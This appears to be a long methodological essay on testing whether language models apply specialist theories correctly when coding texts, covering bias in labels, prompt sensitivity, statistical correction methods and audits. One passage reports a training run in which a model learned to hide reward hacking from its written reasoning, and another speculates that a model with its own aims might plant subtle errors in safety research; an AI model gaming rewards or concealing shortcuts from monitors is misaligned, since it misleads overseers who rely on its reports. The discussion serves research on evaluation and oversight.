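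These errors depended on who was speaking, so they would not cancel out in a large sample as random errors mostly would. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than their neighbours to express low educational ambitions for their children. In ChatGPT's coding that difference disappeared, and parents of sons seemed to have lower ambitions than parents of daughters. A researcher who relied on the model would have reported a finding about sons that the sociologists' labels did not support. According to Pita, the 2025 journal version of the study tested four models, and the best one's errors were related to the speaker's characteristics in ten of the 19 codes, compared with one for the small classifiers.

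Pita concludes that the difficulty of the task can't explain the pattern, because the classifiers handled it. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifiers had learned from the sociologists' own labels. If the sociologists misjudged refugees in some consistent way, the classifiers would tend to copy the mistake and their errors would look unbiased. The models also read machine translations from Bengali, and the interviews held in Rohingya had already gone through an extra translation. This could have given the refugees' answers distinctive wording that influenced the models.

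The prompt is another possible cause. The sociologists distinguished ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a teacher, from aspirations, which are values such as living with dignity. The prompt that Ashwin and colleagues print for religious aspirations instructs the model to look for goals such as attending a religious school or working in an Islamic bank. These seem to be ambitions by the sociologists' definition, and the prompt doesn't explain the distinction. A model that followed this prompt would be matching a list of topics, even if it were capable of applying the theory.

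### Reversing an error by rewording the prompt

Moral foundations theory also has an authority foundation, which concerns respect for leaders, rank and tradition. Pita compares three studies in which models tried to detect it in text. When Rathje and colleagues asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as authority. Bulla and colleagues gave GPT-4 all the foundations at once and asked which applied. People had given the authority label to only 13% to 19% of the comments that GPT-4 labelled as authority.

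Pita reads this as a switch from under-coding to over-coding, but low precision alone doesn't prove over-coding. The ratio of labels assigned by the model to labels assigned by people equals recall divided by precision. A model with a recall of 0.15 and a precision of 0.15 uses the label as often as people do but is usually wrong when it does. These were also separate studies, so more than the wording may have changed.

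A third study, by Abdurahman and colleagues, is better evidence because the texts stayed the same. The model labelled comments as authority 96% more often than people did when the prompt had no worked examples, and 38% less often when it had them. A researcher using the model to measure how much a community talks about authority could therefore have got a figure that was far too high or far too low compared with people's labels, depending on the prompt.

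The care foundation was much more stable across the three studies. Task difficulty probably explains some of the instability on authority, since the best human annotator reached an F1 of 0.87 on care but only 0.67 on authority. Pita argues that difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because the best model reached only 0.25 on authority, far below the best annotator. The rest of the instability fits the idea that the models had reliable verbal cues for care and none for authority, so what they looked for depended on the prompt.

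### The theory-naive instrument

Pita calls a coding instrument theory-naive if it codes texts without using the relations that the theory specifies between a concept, its components and the evidence a text can provide. Here the instrument is the model together with its prompt and procedure. A detailed prompt doesn't prevent this, because a model can receive a full definition and still code the text on some other basis.

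Pita illustrates the idea with a story about a boy and a robot who find an inscription in a cave. It mentions a stone that closed behind three people, their last breath, and an instruction to follow their names. The robot takes it for a warning. The boy has learned that a warning turns readers away from the dead, while a consecration keeps the dead present, and nothing in the inscription turns anyone away. The robot understood the words but misread the inscription because it never asked the question that separates the two kinds of text. Pita's argument doesn't depend on whether language models understand or reason, and Pita takes no position on that.

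The argument relies on a standard that the psychologist Samuel Messick described in 1995. The substantive aspect of construct validity, one of six aspects he listed, requires evidence that people answer a test by the process the theory describes. Agreement with experts doesn't provide that evidence, because experts and models can make the same mistake. Pita cites a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were. The model's ratings correlated with the human raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

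Pita identifies three places where the route to a label can be hidden, and calls them opacities.

- Definitional opacity: the prompt names the concept but not its components. "Does this text express care?" leaves the model to supply its own idea of care.
- Inferential opacity: the prompt lists the components, but the model doesn't identify the passage that supports its judgement on each one.
- Compositional opacity: the model gives a judgement and a passage for each component, but nobody has stated how the judgements combine. A reader can't tell whether a "no" on one component rules the label out or whether two strong "yes" answers can outweigh it.

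An evaluator has to remove them in that order because a model can't cite evidence for components that nobody has listed, and it can't apply a rule for combining judgements without any judgements.

### Splitting care into clauses

Pita's remedy is grain calibration. The researcher splits a concept into the components that the theory requires, then turns each component into yes-or-no questions about the text, called clauses. The model answers each clause and quotes the words that support its answer. A stated rule then combines the answers into a label. The "grain" is how finely the researcher splits the concept. If the split is too coarse, a clause still requires a judgement that the model can't make reliably. If it is too fine, the clauses become questions about language that have little to do with the theory.

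For care, Pita gives three clauses. Detection guards against missing the concept, distinction guards against accepting a neighbouring one, and appraisal asks for the writer's attitude. Pita includes appraisal because otherwise the instrument would label a clinical report of an injury as care. Applied to the two texts about the burned girl, the clauses give these answers:

| Clause | Hospital note | Letter |
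|---|---|---|
| Detection: does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability? | Yes: "severe pain" | Yes: "burned both hands" |
| Distinction: is a sentient being's welfare at stake, beyond mere negative feeling? | Yes: "burns to both hands" | Yes: "sent her back to work" |
| Appraisal: does the writer take an evaluative stance towards the suffering? | No | Yes: "How could anyone treat a child like this?" |
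| Label if care needs all three | Not care | Care |

If the model labels the hospital note as care when asked directly, the table helps to find the error. If the model answered "yes" to appraisal, it misread the note's tone. If it answered "no", this suggests that it could judge that component but didn't use it in its direct answer.

Pita doesn't fix the combining rule in advance but fits it to labels that people have assigned, usually by logistic regression. Each "yes" adds a weight to a total, and the instrument assigns the label if the total is above zero. One possible rule for care is

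total = −5 + 2 × detection + 2 × distinction + 2 × appraisal

where a "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. The letter gets 1 and the note gets −1, so only the letter counts as care. Another possible rule is

total = −2 + 4 × detection + 0.5 × distinction + 0.5 × appraisal

which gives the letter 3 and the note 2.5. Both now count as care, and detection has settled the matter almost alone. The researcher compares the weights with the theory, sees that appraisal hardly counts although the theory requires it, and revises the clauses or the way they split the concept. The researcher then fits the rule again and repeats this until the theory can justify every weight.

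### How much would calibration prove?

In June 2026 Pita described a full demonstration on moral foundations as forthcoming. The paper contains no new data and supports the method with argument and other people's studies. Its main evidence that splitting a judgement helps comes from the speed-dating research, where a decomposition roughly doubled the share of variance that a model's predictions explained. The researchers derived that decomposition from the data afterwards, so the result shows that smaller questions can improve prediction, but not that a theory's own components do.

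The method has a clear advantage over asking a model to explain itself, because the final label is calculated from the clause answers and nobody has to trust the model's account of how it combined them. But it is still unknown how the model answers each clause. It might answer "yes" to appraisal whenever the text contains a question mark. Pita expects this risk to be small if each clause is simple enough. Whether the clauses are that simple needs testing, and one like "Does the writer take an evaluative stance?" may not be.

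Writing components down can also turn them into surface cues. Pita describes a study in which Hou and colleagues split the coding of students' comments into steps. The step for whether a student had developed an original argument looked for words such as "think" and "believe". Giving the model the text that the students were commenting on made it less accurate, even though judging originality requires that text. Pita takes this as a sign that the model was matching words, though the extra length may also have distracted it.

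Earlier in the paper, Pita writes that care has to be distinguishable from fairness, loyalty and authority, but the distinction clause for care separates it only from things like loss, disgust and conflict. Suppose a third writer complains, "The owners paid for the boy's treatment but not the girl's, though they had the same burns. That is unjust." A model could easily answer "yes" to all three clauses, although the complaint is mainly about unequal treatment. The text may express both care and fairness, but the clauses give no way to tell. A fourth clause could cover whether the writer would still object if the owners had treated both children equally badly.

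Fitting the weights raises a problem similar to that of cases on which rival theories agree. In the newspaper example, 90 of the 100 letters that mention suffering also take a moral stance. This leaves only ten letters for testing whether appraisal matters, so its weight would be very uncertain. Pita suggests that when two clauses nearly always get the same answer, the researcher may have split the concept in the wrong place. But the clauses may just happen to go together in that newspaper, in which case the researcher can add texts where the two answers differ, such as hospital notes.

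Calibration also tests the clauses, whereas most people ask a model a single question, such as whether a speech expresses care, and so don't benefit from them. Pita proposes comparing how closely the single question and the clauses each agree with human labels, and treating a large gap as a sign that the single question relies on something outside the theory. A small gap is harder to interpret, because two methods can agree with people equally often while making different mistakes.

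Nozick's text supplies most of the rule for applying his theory, so there is less need to fit weights. An evaluator could ask the model whether the farm's history includes force or fraud, whether anyone has worked out what rectification requires, and whether rectification clearly could not justify the payment. The model would support each answer with a quotation from the case. If the answers are yes, no and no, the theory can't be used to condemn the tax. A model that gives those answers but still condemns the tax when asked directly has identified the theft without applying it to the verdict. This is a different fault from missing the theft, and a better summary of Nozick in the prompt might not correct it.

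### Defining a concept and recognising it

Mancoridis and colleagues found that models can define a concept but fail to use it correctly, even when the concept is simple. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

One response is to require more than a definition before crediting a model with understanding a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this by also requiring several correct yes-or-no classifications, then checking whether the model could get ten more right. The stricter requirement improved the results only modestly, so a few correct applications were not much better than a definition at predicting later ones.

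They also asked models to produce an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then asked in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. Evaluators could apply the same test to a theory without experts. They would ask a model to invent a case in which Nozick's theory gives no grounds for condemning a tax, then present that case in a new conversation and ask what the theory implies about the tax.

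Passing would show only that the model is consistent. A model with a stable caricature of Nozick would invent cases that fit the caricature and then judge them by it. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself about 2% of the time, yet it failed 52% of the tasks that involved editing an example, tied for the worst result of the seven models.

In *Comparing Zero-Shot Large Language Model Prompting with Human Coding of Theory Concepts*, Keith, Pavlik and colleagues tested whether models can recognise a good definition written by someone else. They used 67 student essays from 2014 and 2015 on four theories of crime. Human coders had counted how many of each theory's concepts a student listed, tried to define, and defined correctly. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then made the same judgements.

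| Judgement | Correlation with human totals | Error rate per concept | Average over-crediting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay lists the concept | 0.75 | 11% | 3% of concepts |
| The essay tries to define it | 0.67 | 19% | 7% of concepts |
| The definition is correct | 0.56 | 27% | 25% of concepts |

The models did worse the more a judgement depended on assessing an idea rather than spotting a word. On a theory with six concepts, they credited students with about one and a half too many correct definitions. Putting the correct definition in the prompt did not significantly change the correlations. The choice of model mattered more. Averaged over the three judgements, Claude Sonnet 4 hardly over-credited students, while GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 23% of concepts.

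The true error rates may be higher, because Keith and colleagues compared totals for each theory in an essay. If the human coders accepted a student's definitions of three concepts and a model accepted the definitions of three others, the totals would match and the study would count no error. The researchers also didn't record disagreements between the human coders, so we don't know how often two people would agree on whether a definition is correct. Some of the fall from 0.75 to 0.56 may come from such disagreements.

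### Does written reasoning settle the matter?

Reading a model's reasoning may not show how it reached an answer. The reasoning can influence the answer, as the *MoReBench* experiment with experts' arguments showed, but it can also leave out other influences. Ashwin and colleagues had their models write an interpretation of each passage before labelling it, and the errors still varied with the speaker. Probably few of those interpretations gave the speaker's refugee status as the reason for a label.

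Training can make such omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent.

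Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

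This was one small run, and none of Google's production models came from it. Exploiting a scoring program is also different from labelling a text by its vocabulary. Still, the result shows that whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer depends on how the developer trained it, which users of a closed model usually can't check. A model could learn to write "the principle of rectification applies" because graders like to see it, even if it reached its verdict another way.

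Written reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a model writes that the tax on the stolen farm is unjust because markets are fair, the evaluator has good evidence of a caricature. If it writes that the theft makes rectification relevant, the evaluator can test the claim by changing the case. Removing only the theft should change the verdict. If the theft stays but the victims' descendants are rich instead of poor, the theory still gives no grounds for condemning the payment. If the model now condemns it, its original verdict probably depended on the descendants' poverty, whatever reason it gave.

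### When agreement is enough

For some purposes, it may not matter whether a correct answer came from the theory. A researcher who wants to sort 50,000 newspaper letters needs correct labels, even if the model reaches them by a shortcut. Mancoridis and colleagues accept the statistical part of this argument, that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same source. Pita also exempts simple concepts. Whether a review is positive or negative depends mostly on its words, so a model that reads only the words is measuring the right thing.

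The reply works if the new texts come from the same source, the researcher needs only the labels, and the model's errors don't vary between the groups being compared. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee the last condition. Ashwin and colleagues show that a model can be right about most people and still create a false difference between refugees and their neighbours. A researcher who plans to compare groups should therefore check the model's agreement with experts separately in each group. This requires more expert labels but not a theory of how the model works.

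A coder that agrees with experts on one set of texts can fail on another. The coder that looked for suffering had an F1 of about 0.95 on the newspaper letters. Suppose the researcher runs the same coder on 100 hospital notes. All of them mention suffering, but experts label only five as care, perhaps because a nurse added a complaint about neglect to those five. The coder flags all 100, so its recall is still 1, but its precision is 0.05 and its F1 falls to about 0.10.

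An evaluator can test for this weakness before the texts change by writing unfamiliar cases in which the usual cues and the concept don't appear together. Some should have the cue without the concept, like the hospital note. Others should have the concept without the cue, such as "She waited at the school gate until dark again, and nobody in that family thought to come." This sentence mentions no injury or pain, but its writer plainly condemns the neglect of a child. Specialists should label the unfamiliar cases too, since they may agree with each other less on these, and the evaluator should compare the model's drop in accuracy with the drop in their agreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 80%, the evaluator needs about 75 familiar and 75 unfamiliar cases.

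The same method works for a theory's verdicts. In one version of the farm case, a clerk accepts a gift and enters the wrong family's name in the land register. This is fraud, so rectification applies even though the word "theft" never appears. In another version, every owner bought the land honestly, but the present owner was once the victim of a bicycle theft. The bicycle has no bearing on the title to the land, so Nozick's theory condemns the tax. A model that gets both cases right, along with a few dozen more like them, isn't just reacting to the word "theft", though it could still be using some cue that the evaluator hasn't thought of.

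## Deciding which specialist analysis to delegate

A model that misreads Nozick in one answer out of ten could still be useful to a Nozick scholar, who would notice the mistakes, but it could harm a student who relied on it. Whether to delegate therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and whether the user is likely to catch its mistakes. Four common uses need different tests.

| Use | Error that matters most | Test that bears on it |
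|---|---|---|
| Labelling many texts | Errors that lean one way or affect some groups more than others | Comparison with expert labels on a random sample, group by group |
| Drafting for a specialist to correct | Omissions, which the specialist may not notice | Comparison with work the specialist did before seeing the draft |
| Advising someone who can't check | A confident wrong conclusion | A specialist's audit of randomly chosen real answers |
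| Exploring what a theory might imply | Generic ideas in the theory's vocabulary | The separation experiment, and a count of ideas that specialists find new and sound |

### Labelling many texts

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 newspaper letters express the care foundation, and a model labels 40% of them as care. Experts then read a random sample of 100 letters and find care in 30, while the model labeled 42 of the same 100 as care. The model overcounted by 12 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 letters is 40 − 12 = 28%.

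Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method, which also supplies a margin of error. The margin depends on how much the model's errors vary. Suppose the model made 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the sample. Counting each false alarm as 1, each miss as −1 and each correct label as 0, the average error is 0.12 and the variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.1856. The 95% margin for these 1,000 letters is then

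1.96 × √(0.1856 / 100 × 0.9) = 0.080

or 8 percentage points. (The 0.9 allows for the experts having already read a tenth of the letters.) The true share probably lies between 20% and 36%, so the model's 40% was too high.

The model's labels have added little here, because the experts' 100 labels alone would give 30% with a margin of 8.5 points. The simple correction gives the model's labels full weight, although a fifth of them were wrong. *PPI++* (2023) improves on it by adjusting the weight to the quality of the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula for the weighted estimate, which in this example is 30% + weight × (40% − 42%).

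| Weight on the model's labels | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (experts alone) | 30% | 8.5 points |
| 0.55 (best for this sample) | 28.9% | 6.9 points |
| 1 (simple correction) | 28% | 8.0 points |

Experts working alone would have to read about 146 letters to get a margin of 6.9 points, so using the model has saved them about 46 letters. Researchers can plan for this with the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). If the errors follow the same pattern, a margin of 5 points takes about 173 expert labels with the model and 244 without it.

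Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, applies a similar correction to each text. In its simplest form, the corrected value of a letter is

model's label + (*R* / *π*) × (expert's label − model's label)

where *R* is 1 if an expert read the letter and 0 if not, and *π* is the chance that an expert would read it, here 0.1. A false alarm that the experts caught counts as 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9, and a miss counts as 10. The 1,000 values add up to 400 − 160 + 40 = 280, which is 28% again. A researcher can also average the values separately for different groups of writers, which would correct errors that vary with the speaker, like those Ashwin and colleagues found in the refugee interviews. A value of −9 means nothing for a single letter, however, so the method can't tell anyone which letters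 the model got wrong.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets. On a set of 500 texts about misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate, but its estimates of how common each label was were off by 9 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true figure less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the bias almost disappeared and the intervals contained the true figure 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone, so the method again saved some expert work, but not much.

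Both methods need certain conditions to hold:

- Chance decides which texts the experts read, and the researcher knows each text's probability of selection, which must be above zero. Experts can't just pick the interesting ones.
- The sampled texts come from the same source as the rest.
- The experts' labels are correct.
- The researcher doesn't use the same expert labels to improve the model and to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this makes the intervals too narrow. Revising a prompt until it matches the 100 expert labels would probably have the same effect.

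For theories, the hardest condition to meet is that the experts be correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes it by having ordinary coders label the sample and a senior expert make the final decision on a random part of it. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the senior expert's labels, provided the coders' labels carried useful information. But the method still treats the senior expert's decisions as correct, so two senior experts who read the theory differently will produce different corrected estimates.

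The choice between readings of a concept can affect results more than the model's errors do. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three current models label the same texts under rival published definitions of six concepts, such as protest and terrorism. Gemma 4 31B found protests in 9.1% of 3,249 texts under one definition and in 68.6% under another. A text describing dozens of nurses picketing a hospital counted as a protest under the 2021 edition of one codebook but not under the 2024 edition, which excludes strikes.

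Swapping definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0% of labels, depending on the concept and the model, while rewording a definition without changing its rule changed 1.4% to 22.2%. The 61.0% is misleading because Claude Sonnet 5 gave whole batches of texts about fake news the same label. Swapping had the larger average effect for every concept and every model. This is good evidence that the models used the definitions they received, but it doesn't show that they used them correctly. One of the study's comparisons tests this without experts, because any text that meets a strict definition must also meet a looser version of it. The models rejected 4.5% to 9.6% of the texts under the looser definition of assassination after accepting them under the strict one.

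A researcher with a correct definition can still choose which model and prompt to use. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested 2,361 hypotheses using labels from 18 models. The best models led to a wrong statistical conclusion about 31% of the time, usually by missing a real effect. By choosing among the models and a handful of prompts, a researcher could also have found a "significant" result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. More accurate models reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not eliminate it.

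Correction methods brought false findings down to the expected rate, but they raised by up to 60 percentage points the share of real effects that were missed. This is because the margins are wide, and a study with a margin of 7 points will often miss a real difference of 5. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. A researcher who needs to detect small differences should also plan for several hundred expert labels, and the model may then save little.

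### Drafting for a specialist to correct

Tearfund, a UK Christian charity, reviews evaluation reports on its projects every year. A specialist picks out passages about the difference a project made, assigns each to themes, and records whether the change was positive and whether the passage gives evidence of impact. *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis* (Wen, Clough and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with Tearfund's specialist on ten reports containing 162 such passages.

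Agreement varied widely between parts of the job. GPT-4o, the better model, reached a kappa of 0.91 to 0.95 on whether a change was positive and 0.61 to 0.65 on themes. On evidence of impact, neither model did better than chance, with kappas of at most 0.01. A single score for "analysing reports" would not have shown these differences. With separate scores, a manager might delegate the positive-or-negative judgement, have the expert review the themes and leave evidence of impact to people.

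The comparison had only one expert, so a kappa near zero doesn't show whether the problem was with the models or the category. The reports' writers used different methods, and Tearfund's staff thought this made it hard to recognise evidence of impact consistently. If two of the charity's experts also disagreed about what counts as evidence of impact, a better model wouldn't help until they had agreed on a definition.

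GPT-4o did worse when it had to find the passages itself, with a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.53. At those rates, for every 100 passages the expert wanted, the model would find 53, miss 47 and add about 76 unwanted ones. The expert can delete the unwanted passages but must read the whole report to find the missing ones, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

The expert's comments suggest that omissions are easy to miss. After reviewing GPT-4o's work on five uncoded reports, the expert complained about irrelevant passages but felt that the models had not overlooked many relevant ones. On the ten reports the expert had already coded, the model had missed nearly half of the relevant passages. The two sets of reports were different, but the contrast is a reason to have specialists do some of the work unaided before they see a draft. Timing both methods would also show whether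 the draft saves time. Tearfund's expert thought that the checking needed to maintain confidence in the results would take up much of the time saved.

*Exploring the Potential of Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Qualitative Analysis* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CHALET, a method in which specialists analyse only the answers that human coders and a language model label differently. In the study, a chatbot told participants about Avery, a fictional person with symptoms of depression, and asked how they would react. Human coders labelled 4,145 replies using an established theory of stigma, which covers responses such as anger, fear and refusing help. GPT-4 then labelled the same replies using 23 prompts.

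In 273 replies, the human label differed from GPT-4's under every prompt. Three coders reviewed these and attributed 51 of the disagreements to human error and 41 to model error. They decided that the other 181 replies expressed something the theory's categories didn't cover. For example, one participant would have felt embarrassed by Avery's outburst at a party, which is neither anger nor a lack of pity. Meng and colleagues added embarrassment to the theory, along with other new categories such as paternalism.

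The human errors are a useful warning, because a test that used the human labels as the answer key would have marked the model wrong in all 51 cases. The new categories are harder to assess. The coders knew they were looking for gaps in the theory, and Meng and colleagues don't report a similar search among replies where people and the model agreed. Those replies might have suggested just as many new categories. Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal mistakes that people and models share, so a specialist who uses this method should check a random sample of the agreements.

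### Advising someone who can't check

A user who relies on a model's advice about a theory usually can't tell a caricature from a faithful answer, so someone else has to check a sample. If a specialist checks 60 randomly chosen answers and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 5%. A model with a 5% rate would pass this audit 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). When an audit finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

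| Serious errors found | Answers needed to support a rate below 5% | Answers needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The evaluator should set the number of answers in advance. An evaluator who finds an error and keeps adding answers until the total looks acceptable will pass too many bad models.

The bound also assumes that specialists notice every serious error. If they catch only 80% of them, the bound for a clean audit of 60 answers rises from 4.9% to about 6% (4.9% divided by 0.8). An evaluator can estimate the catch rate by mixing deliberately wrong answers into the sample.

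A low overall error rate can hide a high one on a particular kind of question. Suppose a tenth of the questions about Nozick involve stolen property. A random sample of 60 will contain about six of them, and six correct answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 39% on such questions. Because the popular version of Nozick is wrong about these cases, the evaluator should audit them separately or have the service refer them to a specialist.

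The acceptable rate of serious errors depends on the stakes and on what users would do otherwise. If 10,000 students ask about Nozick and 5% get a seriously wrong answer, 500 are misled. That may still be an improvement if most students would otherwise have relied on a classmate's summary, but not if they could easily have read a good encyclopedia entry. For a ruling in religious law that someone intends to live by, even 1% may be too many. An audit covers only the model and prompt that produced the answers, so an update to either calls for a new audit.

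### Exploring what a theory might imply

A specialist looking for ideas can tolerate a high error rate. If a model suggests ten consequences of Nozick's theory and nine are wrong, the tenth may still be worth pursuing. A model that makes generic suggestions is less useful here than one that is often wrong, because the specialist learns nothing about Nozick's theory from suggestions that would fit any theory.

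The evidence on this use is mixed. Tearfund's expert didn't trust GPT-4o to propose useful themes on its own but thought it could help with brainstorming. When Meng and colleagues let GPT-4 develop new categories without help, it mostly summarised the literal meaning of the replies. They therefore led the work themselves and treated its suggestions as raw material. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced.

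Judging an exploratory idea is harder than judging a label. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the analysis of texts into four levels and proposes a different standard for each. A description should match the source. A set of categories should be coherent and cover the material. An interpretation should have good support in the text and survive comparison with other readings. A theoretical analysis should use an appropriate theory and apply it with discipline. The paper also places 300 items of research on this scale, and most existing systems fall at the shallow end. This result describes what researchers have built, and current models may be capable of more.

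The standards become less exact at each level, and none of them covers original conceptual research, because that includes asking whether the theory itself is right. One argument for delegating such research is that checking an idea is often easier than discovering it. Few people would have invented Newcomb's problem, but many can see why it divides evidential from causal decision theory once someone explains it. A long argument can also be split into steps so that different people and models can look for flaws in them.

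Conceptual errors can still survive much expert attention. Philosophers have argued about the tickle defence for more than 40 years, and no experiment will settle it. A model trained on human approval may learn to write arguments that convince reviewers whether or not they are sound. Models that check each other's work may also miss the same errors, so agreement among five of them could be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

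Research on AI safety raises the same problem with higher stakes. Some of its questions have measurable answers, such as whether a monitoring system catches sabotage that researchers have planted. Others are conceptual, such as what it would mean for a highly capable system to defer to people, or whether good behaviour in tests is a reason to expect it elsewhere. If developers delegate the conceptual questions to models, a subtle mistake could shape how they build and test the next generation of models. A model with aims of its own might have a reason to make such a mistake. But if models speed up research on making AI more capable while people do all the conceptual safety work, safety research could fall behind.

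Neither argument settles how much to delegate, but part of the disagreement can be tested. Evaluators could take sound arguments, plant one error in each, and measure how often reviewers find it. For example, they could defend evidential decision theory's verdict on the smoking lesion with causal decision theory's reason. If specialists catch 36 of 40 planted errors, they can reasonably let a model draft arguments of that kind, but if they catch 15, their approval is weak evidence that the model's work is sound. Evaluators can plant only errors that somebody already understands, so the test would probably overstate how well reviewers catch new ones.

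### Effects beyond the individual user

A small error rate may matter more when millions of people learn about theories from the same few models. Textbooks contain caricatures too, but different authors exaggerate different things, whereas one model may repeat the same distortion to everyone. Readers could come to think that Nozick condemned all redistribution, then repeat the mistake in essays used to train later models. This is plausible but speculative, and testing it would require comparing readers' beliefs about a theory before and after they use a model.

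There is better evidence that models handle some theories worse than others. Atif and colleagues found this for schools of Islamic law, and the *MoReBench* scores suggest the same for moral theories. At Tearfund, when the prompt contained no worked examples, GPT-4o failed to follow its instructions exactly in 23.1% of runs with the charity's own framework and 9.1% with the United Nations' development goals. Its agreement with the expert on themes was almost the same for both, so detailed definitions may make up for much of the disadvantage of an obscure framework. The comparison is rough because the two frameworks were applied to different reports.

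The benefits could also be large. Few schools, charities or local newspapers can hire a specialist in theories of justice, so without a model they would usually have no theoretical analysis at all. A model can also explain its analysis as often as the user asks. These users gain most from cheap analysis and are the least able to check it, so an analysis that quotes the passages of the theory it relies on would serve them better than one that gives only a conclusion.

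Preparing a theory for a model can also expose vagueness that specialists had stopped noticing. In the stigma study, human coders agreed only moderately on whether a reply showed unwillingness to help, with a kappa of 0.56. GPT-4's agreement with the final human labels on that category rose from 0.22 to 0.68 when the prompt included the coders' detailed rules, which suggests that the category's name alone didn't convey much of what the coders meant by it. Mamaev and colleagues let their models answer that a text didn't contain enough information to decide. Gemma gave that answer for 17.1% of texts under one definition of terrorism and 71.2% under another, which shows how much information a news report must contain for each definition to be applied.

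But vagueness is sometimes appropriate. Nozick left rectification open, and Lewis declined to choose among his three analyses. An evaluator who forces either theory to give one answer in every case makes it easier to test but turns it into a caricature.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

- The text and version of the theory, who wrote the expected answers, how often specialists agreed on them, and which cases they contested.
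- The model, its version and the test date, with the full prompts, including those that the evaluators tried and dropped.
- How the evaluators chose the cases, and how many of them separate the theory from its rivals, its caricature and the generic answer.
- Scores for the plain prompt, the theory prompt and a reworded theory prompt, with sample sizes and margins of error.
- False alarms and misses as separate figures, for each group that the study compares.
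- How many answers the theory left undecided, and how the scoring treated them.
- How many answers specialists audited, how they sampled them, what they counted as a serious error, and how many they found.
- The use that the results are meant to support, and who will check the model's work.
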